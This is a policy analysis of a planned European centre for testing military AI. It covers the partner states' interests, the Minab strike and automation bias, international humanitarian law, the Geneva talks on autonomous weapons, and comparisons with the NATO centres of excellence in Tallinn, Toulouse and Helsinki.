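Between 17 and 27 November 2026, Poland celebrated its ties with the Pentagon, declared that it would join the French-led centre and bought Palantir's software. On 17 November, the Polish Ministry of National Defence (2026) reported that the Pentagon had again confirmed its support for a permanent American troop presence. The Rennes conference ended on 20 November, and the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, signed the Palantir contract on 27 November.

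Poland will pay $300 million over five years for the Maven Smart System, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). That is about $60 million a year, roughly a fifth of France's planned annual spending on all of AMIAD. The Polish defence ministry plans to use the software for logistics, cyber defence, training, reconnaissance and command. The software's Polish code name is Saturn, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system* (2026).

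Poland had been moving toward the purchase since 2024, when its cyber command signed a memorandum with Palantir. The ministry followed with a letter of intent in October 2025, and Kosiniak-Kamysz then called the company "the absolute leader in data management", according to PAP's *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC*. In October 2026, Poland was still negotiating, while Germany, France and Switzerland were keeping the company away from sensitive data. Stankiewicz (2026), in *Dane polskiej armii w amerykańskich rękach?*, asked a politician with long experience of state security about the deal, who replied, roughly, "What, is he supposed not to sign?"

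In early November, activists and some politicians in Poland marched to the presidential palace to demand an independent, public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate before anything was signed. Świerczyński (2026) writes in *Czar czy czort?* that no military order had caused such distrust or such protests for a long time.

The ministry replied through *Polska Zbrojna*, a news service run by its own publishing institute. According to that reply, quoted by *Rzeczpospolita*, Poland's special services examined the software, the General Staff and the cyber command compared it with the army's needs, and the state's legal office approved the contract. The army is to have full control over access to the system and its data. Interoperability with NATO's commands was one of the criteria, which favoured Maven because NATO already uses it.

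If these checks were as thorough as the ministry says, they answer much of the case against dependence. But the published account doesn't include how often Saturn misses a vehicle or marks the wrong one, and checking who can log in doesn't measure error rates in a Polish forest in winter. ICAID would be useful to Poland for testing this, and the protesters' demand for an independent review of the software gives the ministry a political reason to use the centre. However, the protesters wanted the audit done before the signing, and it is too late for the centre to do that.

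Poland therefore still has reason to join ICAID after choosing Maven, because a country that has just committed to a supplier for five years needs independent measurements more than one that is still looking. Good test results could also strengthen Poland's negotiating position when the contract comes up for renewal around the end of 2031. Poland would be the only partner whose national army has its own Maven, though Palantir's contract may restrict what Polish officers can tell the others.

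Poland will have plenty of other AI to test. According to Defense News' *Awash with defense cash, Poland rolls out red carpet* (2025), the ministry planned in November 2025 to spend at least 15 billion złoty over three years on drones and defences against them, and had opened an AI Implementation Center for the armed forces that year. In July 2026 the American company Anduril agreed to have its Barracuda-500M cruise missile built in Bydgoszcz, according to Jennings's *Poland to build Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in agreement with Anduril Industries* (2026).

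Kosiniak-Kamysz said that month that Poland had invested in both its transatlantic and its European relations (Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Poland has signed an agreement on servicing the PAC-3 missiles in Europe* (2026)). Most of Poland's big purchases in this field have been American, and a few posts in Rennes would be a cheap contribution to the European side, which probably partly explains its declaration. Taking part would appeal less to Poland if France tried to use the centre to promote Arcadia, a competitor to the system Poland had just bought.

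### Sweden

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an AI agent from Helsing. The flights simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots are too far apart to see each other. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire, and the pilot could take back control. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the work as part of its studies for a future fighter.

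The trial showed that Saab could put a new AI agent into an existing fighter and let it fly safely under supervision. But three flights are too few to show much about how reliable the agent is. Even if it made no serious mistakes, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that it would make one on fewer than about 63% of similar flights. Saab would need about 300 flights without a serious mistake to get that figure below 1%, and fighter flights are expensive.

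Developers therefore do most of the testing in simulators, which can run thousands of fights overnight. But it is hard to know how closely a simulator matches the real aircraft, particularly when an enemy is jamming the aircraft's radar. One way to check is to use the simulator to predict the results of each real flight and record where the predictions are wrong. Sweden could ask ICAID to develop a common procedure for this. Germany and Italy will face the same problem with their own future aircraft, so the three countries could share the cost.

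Sweden would probably gain more than Germany from each person it sent. It has about ten million people and cannot develop separate test methods for every kind of military AI. It joined NATO only in 2024, so it has had less time than the others to establish itself in the alliance's expert networks. But giving up four or five specialists would be harder for Sweden than for Germany. Some of the Swedes who know how to evaluate an AI agent in a fighter jet presumably work for Saab, the procurement agency or the national defence research agency, none of which can easily spare them.

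Saab gives Sweden commercial reasons both to take part and to be careful. France ordered two of the company's GlobalEye surveillance aircraft at the end of 2025, so the two countries already share a large project. But Saab's fighters compete with France's Rafale, and detailed results from the Centaur trials would interest the Rafale's maker, Dassault. Sweden would no doubt prefer to share how the trials were run and keep most of the results to itself.

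Sweden depends on American suppliers mainly for hardware. The Gripen E has a General Electric engine, so Washington can influence its export, and Swedish air defence uses the Patriot system. A European test of AI software would not reduce either dependence. It would help Sweden combine parts from several suppliers, as the country has done for decades, now that some of those parts use AI to make decisions.

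### Why Britain is missing

Four of the five states behind ICAID, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, also belong to the E5, whose fifth member is Britain rather than Sweden. The E5 defence ministers have met regularly since November 2024. In March 2025 they jointly reaffirmed their support for Ukraine, as the French Ministry of the Armed Forces reported. All six countries have signed a letter of intent on long-range strike weapons, according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Arctic Sentry, defence spending and continued strengthening of defensive capabilities*.

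| | E5 ministers | Long-range strike letter | ICAID, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | Host |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Intends to join |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Intends to join |
| Poland | Yes | Yes | Intends to join |
| Sweden | No | Yes | Intends to join |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Has not declared |

The strike letter suggests that Britain has no general objection to working with these countries, even outside NATO's structures. But the E5 can agree on a political position quickly, whereas ICAID needs people to move to Brittany and partners to pay them. E5 membership is therefore a poor guide to whether a country will join ICAID.

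London's reasons for not joining are not publicly known. In September 2025 the British defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir that could bring the company contracts worth up to £750 million over five years. These close ties may be a factor, but a contract with Palantir evidently does not rule out joining, since Poland bought the company's Maven system and still declared its intention to join.

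The EU might also help explain Britain's absence, but this explanation is rather weak because ICAID is not an EU body and nothing in the published plans excludes Britain. All five ICAID states are EU members, and Britain's talks about joining the EU's defence loan scheme, SAFE, collapsed in November 2025 over how much Britain should pay. That experience might make British officials wary of another project whose costs are unclear.

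The change of plan in November explains at least as much. Britain had backed a NATO centre in October, and officials who had prepared for that had about a week between the French announcement and the end of the conference to decide on a different body that had no founding texts or budget. Germany and Italy had no more time, but a declaration may have been easier for governments that saw the centre as part of a wider European effort. Britain also has its own defence AI centre and may simply want to read the founding texts first.

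Britain will have less influence over the texts if it joins after March. In the meantime, ICAID would lack a country with unusual experience of testing language models, which the British government's AI Security Institute has done since 2023. The institute is civilian, but its methods for finding out what a model can do and how its safeguards fail would be useful to an army.

Le Monde Informatique did not name the six countries that had shown interest earlier. If Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden were among them, two have yet to declare. Britain may be one, and the other is unknown.

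### Where the partners' interests could clash

The partners will first have to decide how much control France should have. At the minimum staffing, France would fill half the posts. If votes were in proportion to staff, France could block any proposal and would need only one ally to pass its own. With one vote per country, the other four could overrule France, even though it provides the building and half the staff. A compromise might give each country one vote on most matters and require unanimity on the budget and the choice of director.

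The division of the 17 non-French posts is also undecided. If the four partners filled them in proportion to their economies, Germany would send about nine people, Italy five, Poland two and Sweden one. Germany would then have more than half of the foreign staff and could reasonably ask for the deputy director's post, or for a German director after the first French one. Equal shares would cost Germany less but be a heavy commitment for Sweden.

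At an assumed €150,000 per post per year, the whole staff would cost about €5 million annually. The €50 million that Germany plans to spend on its internet research tool would cover ten years of that. Finding qualified people should be harder than finding the money. The Saturn project most needs someone like a Polish major who understands both artillery and machine learning, and her superiors might send someone else to Rennes.

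Competition between companies is harder to manage because test results can decide sales. ICDS argues that Europeans need to build an entire European AI ecosystem through national and collective efforts, and each partner will want its own companies at the centre of it. A common test of how well systems recognise vehicles in satellite images might favour one supplier, while a test using radar data might favour another. Even a technical choice, such as how heavily to count false alarms, could lead to a commercial dispute.

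The companies have ties across national borders, which should help keep testing fair. Germany's Helsing supplied the AI agent for Sweden's Gripen fighter, Sweden's Saab owns a small share of Helsing, and Helsing announced a partnership with France's Mistral in 2025. France's ChapsVision is competing for German orders. If the Swedish government tried to rig a test against German software, it would damage a product on its own fighter.

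Differences over the United States could be more serious. Poland sees American troops as essential to its survival and is buying American software and missiles, while France considers dependence on American software dangerous in itself. Germany shares some of that worry but still buys American aircraft, and Italy and Sweden would probably prefer not to take sides. The five can agree to measure how a system behaves when its supplier stops supporting it. They are much less likely to agree to recommend that governments stop buying from the United States, so ICAID will be safer if it publishes measurements and leaves purchasing decisions to governments.

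Such differences can stall Franco-German arms projects. The two countries' planned joint fighter, the core of the Future Combat Air System, was stuck for much of 2025 because Dassault and Airbus could not agree on who should lead and how to divide the work. The governments missed their target of reaching a decision by the end of that year. In July 2026 they promised to define a common standard for combat aircraft and drones, which is less ambitious than building the same aircraft and closer to what ICAID would do. Germany's acquisition of Helsing's source code also suggests that it wants to control its own mission software, whatever France builds.

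The joint tank has caused somewhat less conflict than the fighter. In 2025 two French and two German companies founded a project company in Cologne with equal shares. That settled the question of control on paper, but the armies do not expect the tank before the 2040s. ICAID can't take that long, because AI changes every few months. Its partners also have far less to argue over, since it will not award contracts worth billions or decide where to put a factory. The quarrels over the fighter were about who would build it, and the partners in Rennes have a good chance of avoiding similar ones as long as nobody uses the centre to choose between competing suppliers.

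## The case for limits on military AI before wider use

The French ministry wants ICAID to speed up the use of AI in military operations. People who favour limits think governments should agree on what armies may not do with AI, and on who is responsible for its mistakes, before they set up a centre to help armies adopt it.

The argument for limits on military AI is older than ICAID and applies to it by extension. Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners have made it for more than ten years, mainly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The dpa-AFX report on the Rennes conference, carried by onvista, quotes no critic of the centre, but it is only two paragraphs long, so this is weak evidence that there are none. French legislators who have looked at the project support it. In a Senate report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et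 l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) urged the government to keep pursuing it. They also wrote that some allies, above all the United States, want NATO to have fewer Centres of Excellence.

### Errors at speed

Suppose a headquarters approves 20 targets a day and one in a hundred is wrong. It will attack a wrong target about once every five days. If software lets the same staff approve 1,000 a day at the same error rate, they will attack ten wrong targets a day. Even if the software halves the error rate, they will attack five. A careful check that takes two hours per target would need 2,000 working hours a day. A commander who doesn't have 200 spare analysts working ten-hour days will shorten the checks.

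Air defence crews faced this problem long before modern AI. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that their training taught them to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have corrected its classification.

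The most serious recent case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

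American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Palantir's Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets.

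Erfan's headline overstates the investigators' findings. They listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts, and the Pentagon has not published their review. Armies can also make this mistake without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American officials used outdated maps and databases. In Minab, AI seems to have changed how people checked targets, because those who would once have spent hours on a target could assume that the software had done the work.

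Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may be sensible, since a program can compare thousands of targets with recent satellite images faster than any analyst, but someone first has to measure how often the program overlooks a school.

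### Why operators defer to machines

Experiments suggest that Central Command's staff were not unusually careless. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, briefly showed more than 500 volunteers images of enemies and civilians. The volunteers then decided from memory whether to fire on one of the people shown, and a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

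The volunteers were not officers and nobody's life depended on them, so the exact figures won't apply in a headquarters. Officers have more training, but they are also more tired and more rushed.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers react in the same way, a half-day course on a new AI tool could make staff defer to it more than they would with no training.

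ICAID could measure this fairly cheaply. Testers would give staff officers 100 alerts, 20 of them deliberately wrong, and count how many of the 20 they reject. They would then repeat the exercise at three in the morning, giving the officers half as much time. Testing only the software would miss this part of the risk, because in practice the officer and the program make the decision together.

### Who answers for a mistake

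After Minab, a Palantir spokesman said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, 凤凰网 reported. Some users had expected the software to find such flaws. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision, but he was not describing the findings of the unpublished inquiry. As of September, the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

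The law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever software they use, but it is less clear about individuals. A court normally has to find intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime, and an officer who trusted a wrong alert may have had neither. The UN mission nevertheless saw grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

Responsibility is harder to assign in a multinational force. If French software marks a vehicle, a German headquarters forwards the alert and a Polish battery fires, each country can blame the other two. ICAID is meant to make such cooperation easier, so its partners have more reason than most to agree beforehand on who has to check what.

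### Pressure to follow

Drone software on the Ukrainian front lasts less than 12 weeks before the enemy finds a flaw it may be able to exploit, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. Le Gleut and colleagues estimate that a countermeasure to a new technology appears after six weeks on average. An army that spends six months on tests and legal review will field software that the enemy can already defeat, so each side is tempted to cut back on both.

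The senators' advice shows this pressure at work in a country that officially favours limits. They want France to accept increasingly autonomous systems for defensive purposes "without multiplying new norms" that would make it fall behind, and they repeatedly mention less restrictive competitors. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) places France's robotic unit, Pendragon, in the same line of development as Russian combat robots tested in Ukraine and China's plans for "intelligentised" warfare.

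Any limits on the French army's use of AI will have to come from the state, because companies are unlikely to set them. Anthropic tried to bar the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal dispute with the Pentagon. According to an AFP report published on Space War, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, the French forces' main AI supplier, accepts responsibility for choosing customers but guarantees "total sovereignty over weapons operation".

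The senators and the campaigners agree that a country acting alone would put itself at a disadvantage. The senators conclude that France should avoid new rules, while the campaigners conclude that the rules must be international.

### The law that already applies

Military AI is already subject to international law. The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds all five ICAID states but not the United States. A report published by Vie publique, a French government site, states as a principle that neither self-defence nor a Security Council resolution can justify breaking the law of armed conflict.

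The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. If it is unclear whether a school or a house serves a military purpose, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it does not. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

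The same software can help an army obey these rules or break them. On the hypothetical patrol, most alerts were false. A battery that fired on all of them would plainly violate distinction, but an analyst who checked them first would help the army meet its duty of precaution. No test can establish how many civilian deaths a destroyed launcher justifies under the rule of proportionality. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but a commander must weigh that number against the military gain.

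Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Sweden has had a procedure for this since 1974. States need not publish their reviews or show them to allies. The article leaves open whether it covers a command system like Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire weapons, and whether a software update that changes a detector's error rates calls for a new review. If ICAID's partners decided that both require review, their lawyers could all work from the same test reports.

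The EU's AI Act does not fill these gaps, because it excludes military, defence and national security uses. The legislators argued that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is better suited to regulating the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act could apply if a police force borrowed an army's image recognition program. As a result, European law sets rules on human oversight for software that ranks job applicants but not for software that ranks military targets. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

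### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and have spent much of that time on definitions. In April 2026 a researcher at the University of Namur told Le Monde (2026) that, without an agreed legal definition, it was difficult to say whether the AI systems in use on the battlefield were autonomous. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

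The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, the week of the Rennes conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia and the United States opposed the plan.

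*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday, it still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, though it no longer said the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

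A group of government experts will therefore work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Løvold thinks that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. That seems right if Russia keeps its veto, although a treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that already accept limits.

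None of the five ICAID states was among the seven states that led the push for a protocol in Geneva. All five have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. They also supported the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, also in 2023. Poland appears to have abstained on the follow-up resolutions of 2024 and 2025. Another resolution in October 2026 received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but the total does not show how each of the five voted.

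Le Gleut and colleagues name Germany, Italy and Sweden among the countries that share France's opposition to fully autonomous weapons. Poland is not on their list, which may be incomplete. Poland borders Russia, so it has an obvious reason to be wary of limits that Russia rejects. The partners could disagree over this when they write ICAID's founding texts.

### What France rejects and what it accepts

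France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on 14 July". France defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human supervision and outside any chain of command. Such a weapon could also change its goals beyond its original programming. France considers these weapons incompatible with humanitarian law because nobody could guarantee that they would comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

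French doctrine accepts what it calls lethal weapon systems integrating autonomy. A commander sets the objective, the rules of engagement, and the limits in space and time, and the machine may then carry out some tasks by itself. A person who approves each shot is "in the loop". French doctrine also allows the commander to be "on the loop", setting the conditions, supervising and able to interrupt, but not approving every shot.

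The ban covers little. Hardly any general would want a weapon that ignored orders and chose its own goals, so France gives up almost nothing by rejecting it. France accepts weapons that pick their own targets within limits set by a commander, including many that campaigners want to restrict. EGE's *Doctrine militaire et transformation des conflits*, a report from a Paris business school, describes a tension between the growing autonomy of weapons and the traditional French emphasis on human control.

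The senators reply that armies already use partly autonomous weapons, such as the "fire and forget" missile, which nobody can redirect after launch. They add that lethality is no longer the issue when drones fight drones, and that swarms of drones may attack faster than people can respond. The last point is strong because a crew facing 50 incoming drones cannot approve each shot. A gun that shoots down drones over an empty field also endangers few civilians. The missile is a weaker example because someone has usually chosen its target before firing it.

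### Pendragon

The doctrine becomes unclear with Pendragon, a robot unit project that AMIAD runs with the French army's future combat command. The first unit is due in 2027 with about twenty of the 75 robots that AMIAD eventually wants. AMIAD told the Senate that a tactical reasoning program would direct the robots, revise its plan in real time and propose options that are new to current army doctrine. In mid-2026, the army was still writing the rules for using the unit.

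Suppose a captain orders her unit to clear a wood of enemy vehicles between four and six in the morning. She lists the types of vehicle it may attack and forbids firing within 300 metres of a village. A ground robot then finds a vehicle of a listed type. The captain is "in the loop" if the robot sends her a picture and waits for approval, and "on the loop" if it fires unless she stops it within ten seconds. The doctrine allows both.

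If the enemy jams the radio link, the captain can no longer interrupt the robot, so under one part of the doctrine it should hold its fire. But it is still acting within limits she set, much like a missile after launch, and by that reasoning it may shoot. The comparison is misleading because a missile usually flies for seconds or minutes towards a target that a person chose, while the robot could search for two hours and choose its own target, and a farmer might drive into the wood during that time.

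This case is likely to be common. Rondepierre, discussing jamming, told the French Ministry of Defence that AI gives a drone enough autonomy to reach its target "whatever the environment". Autonomy is therefore most useful to the army when human supervision fails. France could settle the matter with a rule that robots which lose contact may move, observe and return, but may not attack people or crewed vehicles. The rule would reduce Pendragon's military value, and the plans published so far do not include such a limit.

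### The ministry's reply

In its programme for the military talks at the 2025 Paris AI summit, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces acknowledged that AI raises "legitimate concerns" about international and humanitarian law, but said armies can use AI responsibly if they master it. An army cannot take every feasible precaution, as humanitarian law requires, if it doesn't know how often its software is wrong, and it needs test methods and its own engineers to find out. On this view, delaying ICAID would leave armies using the same AI while knowing less about its faults.

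AMIAD already has a unit called SANGRIA that assesses the risks of algorithms for defence systems. It looks at the whole system, including how people can supervise it or take back control. This is the right approach, because a test of image recognition alone would not have revealed that a note about the school in Minab was in the wrong database.

The reply makes a convincing case for testing but a weaker one against limits. A test can show that a detector mistakes one tractor in 200 for a launcher, but not whether that error rate is low enough to justify firing, or whether some decisions should stay with people even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. SANGRIA also belongs to the agency that builds the systems and is responsible for speeding up their use. Its engineers may be entirely honest, but outsiders have no way to check.

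### What the founding texts could contain

The partners could answer much of the objection in the founding texts, which they have yet to write. The easiest commitment would be to publish the centre's evaluation standards. The results for particular weapons would stay secret, but parliaments, courts and the Red Cross could see what an army has to test before deployment, including how often officers reject wrong alerts. Publication would also help the experts in Geneva, who have until the end of 2028 to describe human control in terms states can verify.

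A duty to share incident reports would be harder to agree on but probably more useful. Each member could have 60 days to report any case in which AI contributed to an attack on the wrong target, or nearly did. The report would explain what the software showed, what the operator checked and what information did not reach them, without naming the unit. Airlines have learned a lot from confidential reports of near misses, because near misses are much more common than crashes. Armies would need an assurance that the centre would not pass reports to prosecutors, and victims' lawyers would object with good reason. The partners could limit the assurance to near misses.

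Excluding certain uses would be the most contentious step. If the texts excluded only fully autonomous weapons as France defines them, all five could sign without changing anything. A more meaningful clause would bar the centre from helping to deploy weapons that select people as targets without human approval. Poland might resist, and France would have to decide what Pendragon may do when it loses contact.

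Such a clause would bind only the centre, not the members' armies, unless the partners chose to go further. It could do harm if it also stopped ICAID from testing the excluded weapons, because a member that built one anyway would have to test it alone. The clause should therefore forbid the centre from helping to deploy these weapons but allow it to test them and warn the other members about what it finds.

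## What earlier centres show about the points in dispute

Disagreements about ICAID mostly concern four issues. Supporters of a NATO centre think armies will use its work only if the alliance accredits it, while France is counting on them to use it without accreditation. Sceptics doubt that 34 people who build no software can change what armies buy or how they use it. Some Europeans hope common test methods will make them less dependent on American suppliers, although such methods could also help an American supplier prove that its product is better. People who want limits on military AI doubt that one body can both promote the technology and restrain it.

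ICAID has no track record yet, but three older centres do. Estonia hosts a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and France leads the NATO-accredited space centre in Toulouse. Finland hosts a centre in Helsinki on hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. It has no NATO accreditation and is open to all EU and NATO countries. None of the three specialises in testing AI, so they are a better guide to how such centres grow than to ICAID's subject.

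### Tallinn

Estonia proposed a cyber defence centre in 2004, the year it joined NATO, and the head of Allied Command Transformation approved the concept in 2006. In 2007, politically motivated cyber attacks hit Estonia. The centre, known as CCDCOE, describes the attacks in *Our mission & vision* as a "wake-up call" for other nations. Seven countries founded it in May 2008, about four years after the proposal, and NATO accredited it only five months later, in October.

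Germany and Italy were among the founders, but the United States was not. By August 2023 every ally sponsored the centre, which NATO Allied Command Transformation called the largest in the network. It now has 39 members, some from outside NATO.

The centre is best known for the Locked Shields exercise and the Tallinn Manual. In Locked Shields, held every year since 2010, national teams defend computer networks and critical infrastructure against a simulated large-scale attack. The 2025 exercise had 4,000 participants from more than 40 countries. The Tallinn Manual explains how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Work on it began in 2009, and the first edition came out in 2013. Nineteen legal experts wrote the second edition, published in 2017, and legal advisers from nearly 50 states took part in the wider process.

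### Toulouse

NATO's Military Committee chose France to lead the space centre, NATO Space COE, on 29 January 2021. The first founding conference, that November, produced a common concept after three days of "intense debates", according to the centre. A second conference in March 2022 was meant to finish the founding documents and divide the posts among the countries. Fifteen countries signed the operational memorandum in January 2023, and NATO accredited the centre that July.

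The founders of the NATO Space Centre of Excellence planned for about fifty staff and full operational capability in 2025. The centre announced that it had reached full capability in January 2026, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Space Centre of Excellence Reaches Full Operational Capability* (2026). It had moved into its own building only the previous autumn, close to the French space command and the French space agency, as ICAID would be to AMIAD.

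The centre's largest task is to write NATO's doctrine for space operations. It took this over in April 2024, released two drafts in 2025 and hoped to publish the final text in 2026. It also coordinates the alliance's space training and helped develop NATO's first space wargame.

In January 2026 the United States and Canada were negotiating to become sponsors. This makes it less likely that the United States resisted the Rennes project simply because France would lead it, though American officials may care more about space than about common tests for AI.

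### Helsinki

The Helsinki centre, Hybrid CoE, began with an EU proposal in April 2016 that member states consider setting up such a centre. By the centre's own account, the EU and NATO both endorsed the idea on 6 December 2016, and nine countries, including France, Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United States, founded the centre on 11 April 2017.

When Albania joined, Hybrid CoE had 36 members, covering every EU and NATO country. The United States withdrew in January 2026, leaving 35. The Trump administration argued that the centre and other bodies it was leaving were duplicative, inefficient and out of line with American priorities, according to *America’s Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF.

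Six months earlier, Laird (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Evolution of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats*. Laird visited the centre in 2018, when it seemed like a "boutique shop", and found its later growth "quite amazing". Both judgements are opinions. A more concrete point in the centre's favour is its claim to be the only body that enables the EU and NATO to hold exercises on hybrid threats together.

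### The three centres beside ICAID

| | Tallinn | Toulouse | Helsinki | ICAID (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public step | Estonian proposal, 2004 | NATO chose France, January 2021 | EU proposal, April 2016 | French announcement, November 2026 |
| Founding | May 2008 | January 2023 | April 2017 | Commitments due March 2027, opening due summer 2027 |
| NATO accreditation | October 2008 | July 2023 | None | France wants it later |
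| Full operational capability | – | January 2026 | – | During 2027 |
| Founding countries | 7 | 15 | 9 | France and four that intend to join |
| Members in 2026 | 39 | 15 | 35 | None yet |
| Staff | – | About 50 planned | – | At least 34 |
| Budget | Members pay; no total given | Sponsors pay; no total given | – | Undecided |
| Main outputs | Locked Shields, Tallinn Manual, courses, cyber doctrine | Draft space doctrine, training, exercise support | Research, training, joint EU–NATO exercises | Test methods, exchange of experience |

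The staffing and funding figures are too incomplete to show what any of these centres achieves per euro. CCDCOE says its members staff and fund it but gives no totals, and NATO Space COE gives a planned headcount but no budget.

Evidence of the centres' effect is also limited. NATO periodically reassesses whether each centre still meets the criteria for accreditation, and it counts courses, projects and people trained across the whole network. A centre could do well on both measures without changing what armies do. NATO Allied Command Transformation proposed a better measure for Toulouse, which is whether others adopt, reuse and integrate what the centre produces.

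The Toulouse centre's dates make ICAID's calendar look optimistic. The Toulouse centre took 14 months to go from its first founding conference to a signed memorandum, while ICAID's partners plan to do it in about four. It then took three years to reach full operational capability. At that pace, ICAID would reach that stage in the spring of 2030.

ICAID should be quicker than that, because it needs fewer staff and has fewer partners to satisfy. Helsinki's founders signed only four months after the EU and NATO endorsed the idea, so a signature in March 2027 is possible. Full capability by December 2027 is much less likely. A delay of a year or two would be normal for such a body and wouldn't show that the idea was wrong. If most of the 17 foreign posts were still empty at the end of 2028, that would be an early sign of real trouble.

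### Does accreditation decide whether armies use a centre's work?

The Tallinn centre's record offers evidence both for and against the importance of NATO accreditation. The Tallinn Manual owes much of its standing to the lawyers who wrote it and the governments that sent advisers. Those governments far outnumbered NATO's members, and the ones outside the alliance had little reason to care whether NATO had accredited the centre. But since 2018 the centre has coordinated cyber defence training for all NATO bodies, and it is the custodian of the alliance's doctrine for cyber operations. NATO would be very unlikely to give both jobs to a centre it had not accredited.

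The Helsinki centre is the best evidence for the French position, because every EU and NATO country joined it even though it had no accreditation. However, the EU and NATO had both endorsed it before it was set up, and nobody has done that for ICAID. Membership is also a weak measure of use, because a government can join a centre, send someone to the yearly meeting and ignore the centre's reports.

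Britain's choices show that little can be inferred from which countries join a centre. It signed up to the accredited centre in Toulouse and backed a NATO centre in Rennes, but it has not declared support for ICAID. Those choices alone suggest that accreditation matters a great deal to Britain, but it was also one of the nine founders of the Helsinki centre, which NATO has not accredited.

Accreditation also does not guarantee that a centre will work quickly or keep its members. Two and a half years after NATO accredited the Toulouse centre, its doctrine was still a draft. The United States is giving up its leading role at the accredited centre in Norfolk.

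The three cases cannot settle the matter, because they differ in subject, age and host as well as in their relationship with NATO. Tallinn also spent only five months without accreditation, so there is almost nothing from before accreditation to compare with what came after. ICAID may provide a better test, since it would start without accreditation and might gain it later.

If a NATO command or an army outside the founding group adopts one of ICAID's methods while the centre is still unaccredited, France will have been largely right. If outsiders adopt the methods only after accreditation, NATO's supporters will have the better case, although the methods may also have improved in the meantime. If even the founding members don't use them, the problem is not the lack of accreditation, and NATO accreditation would probably not solve it.

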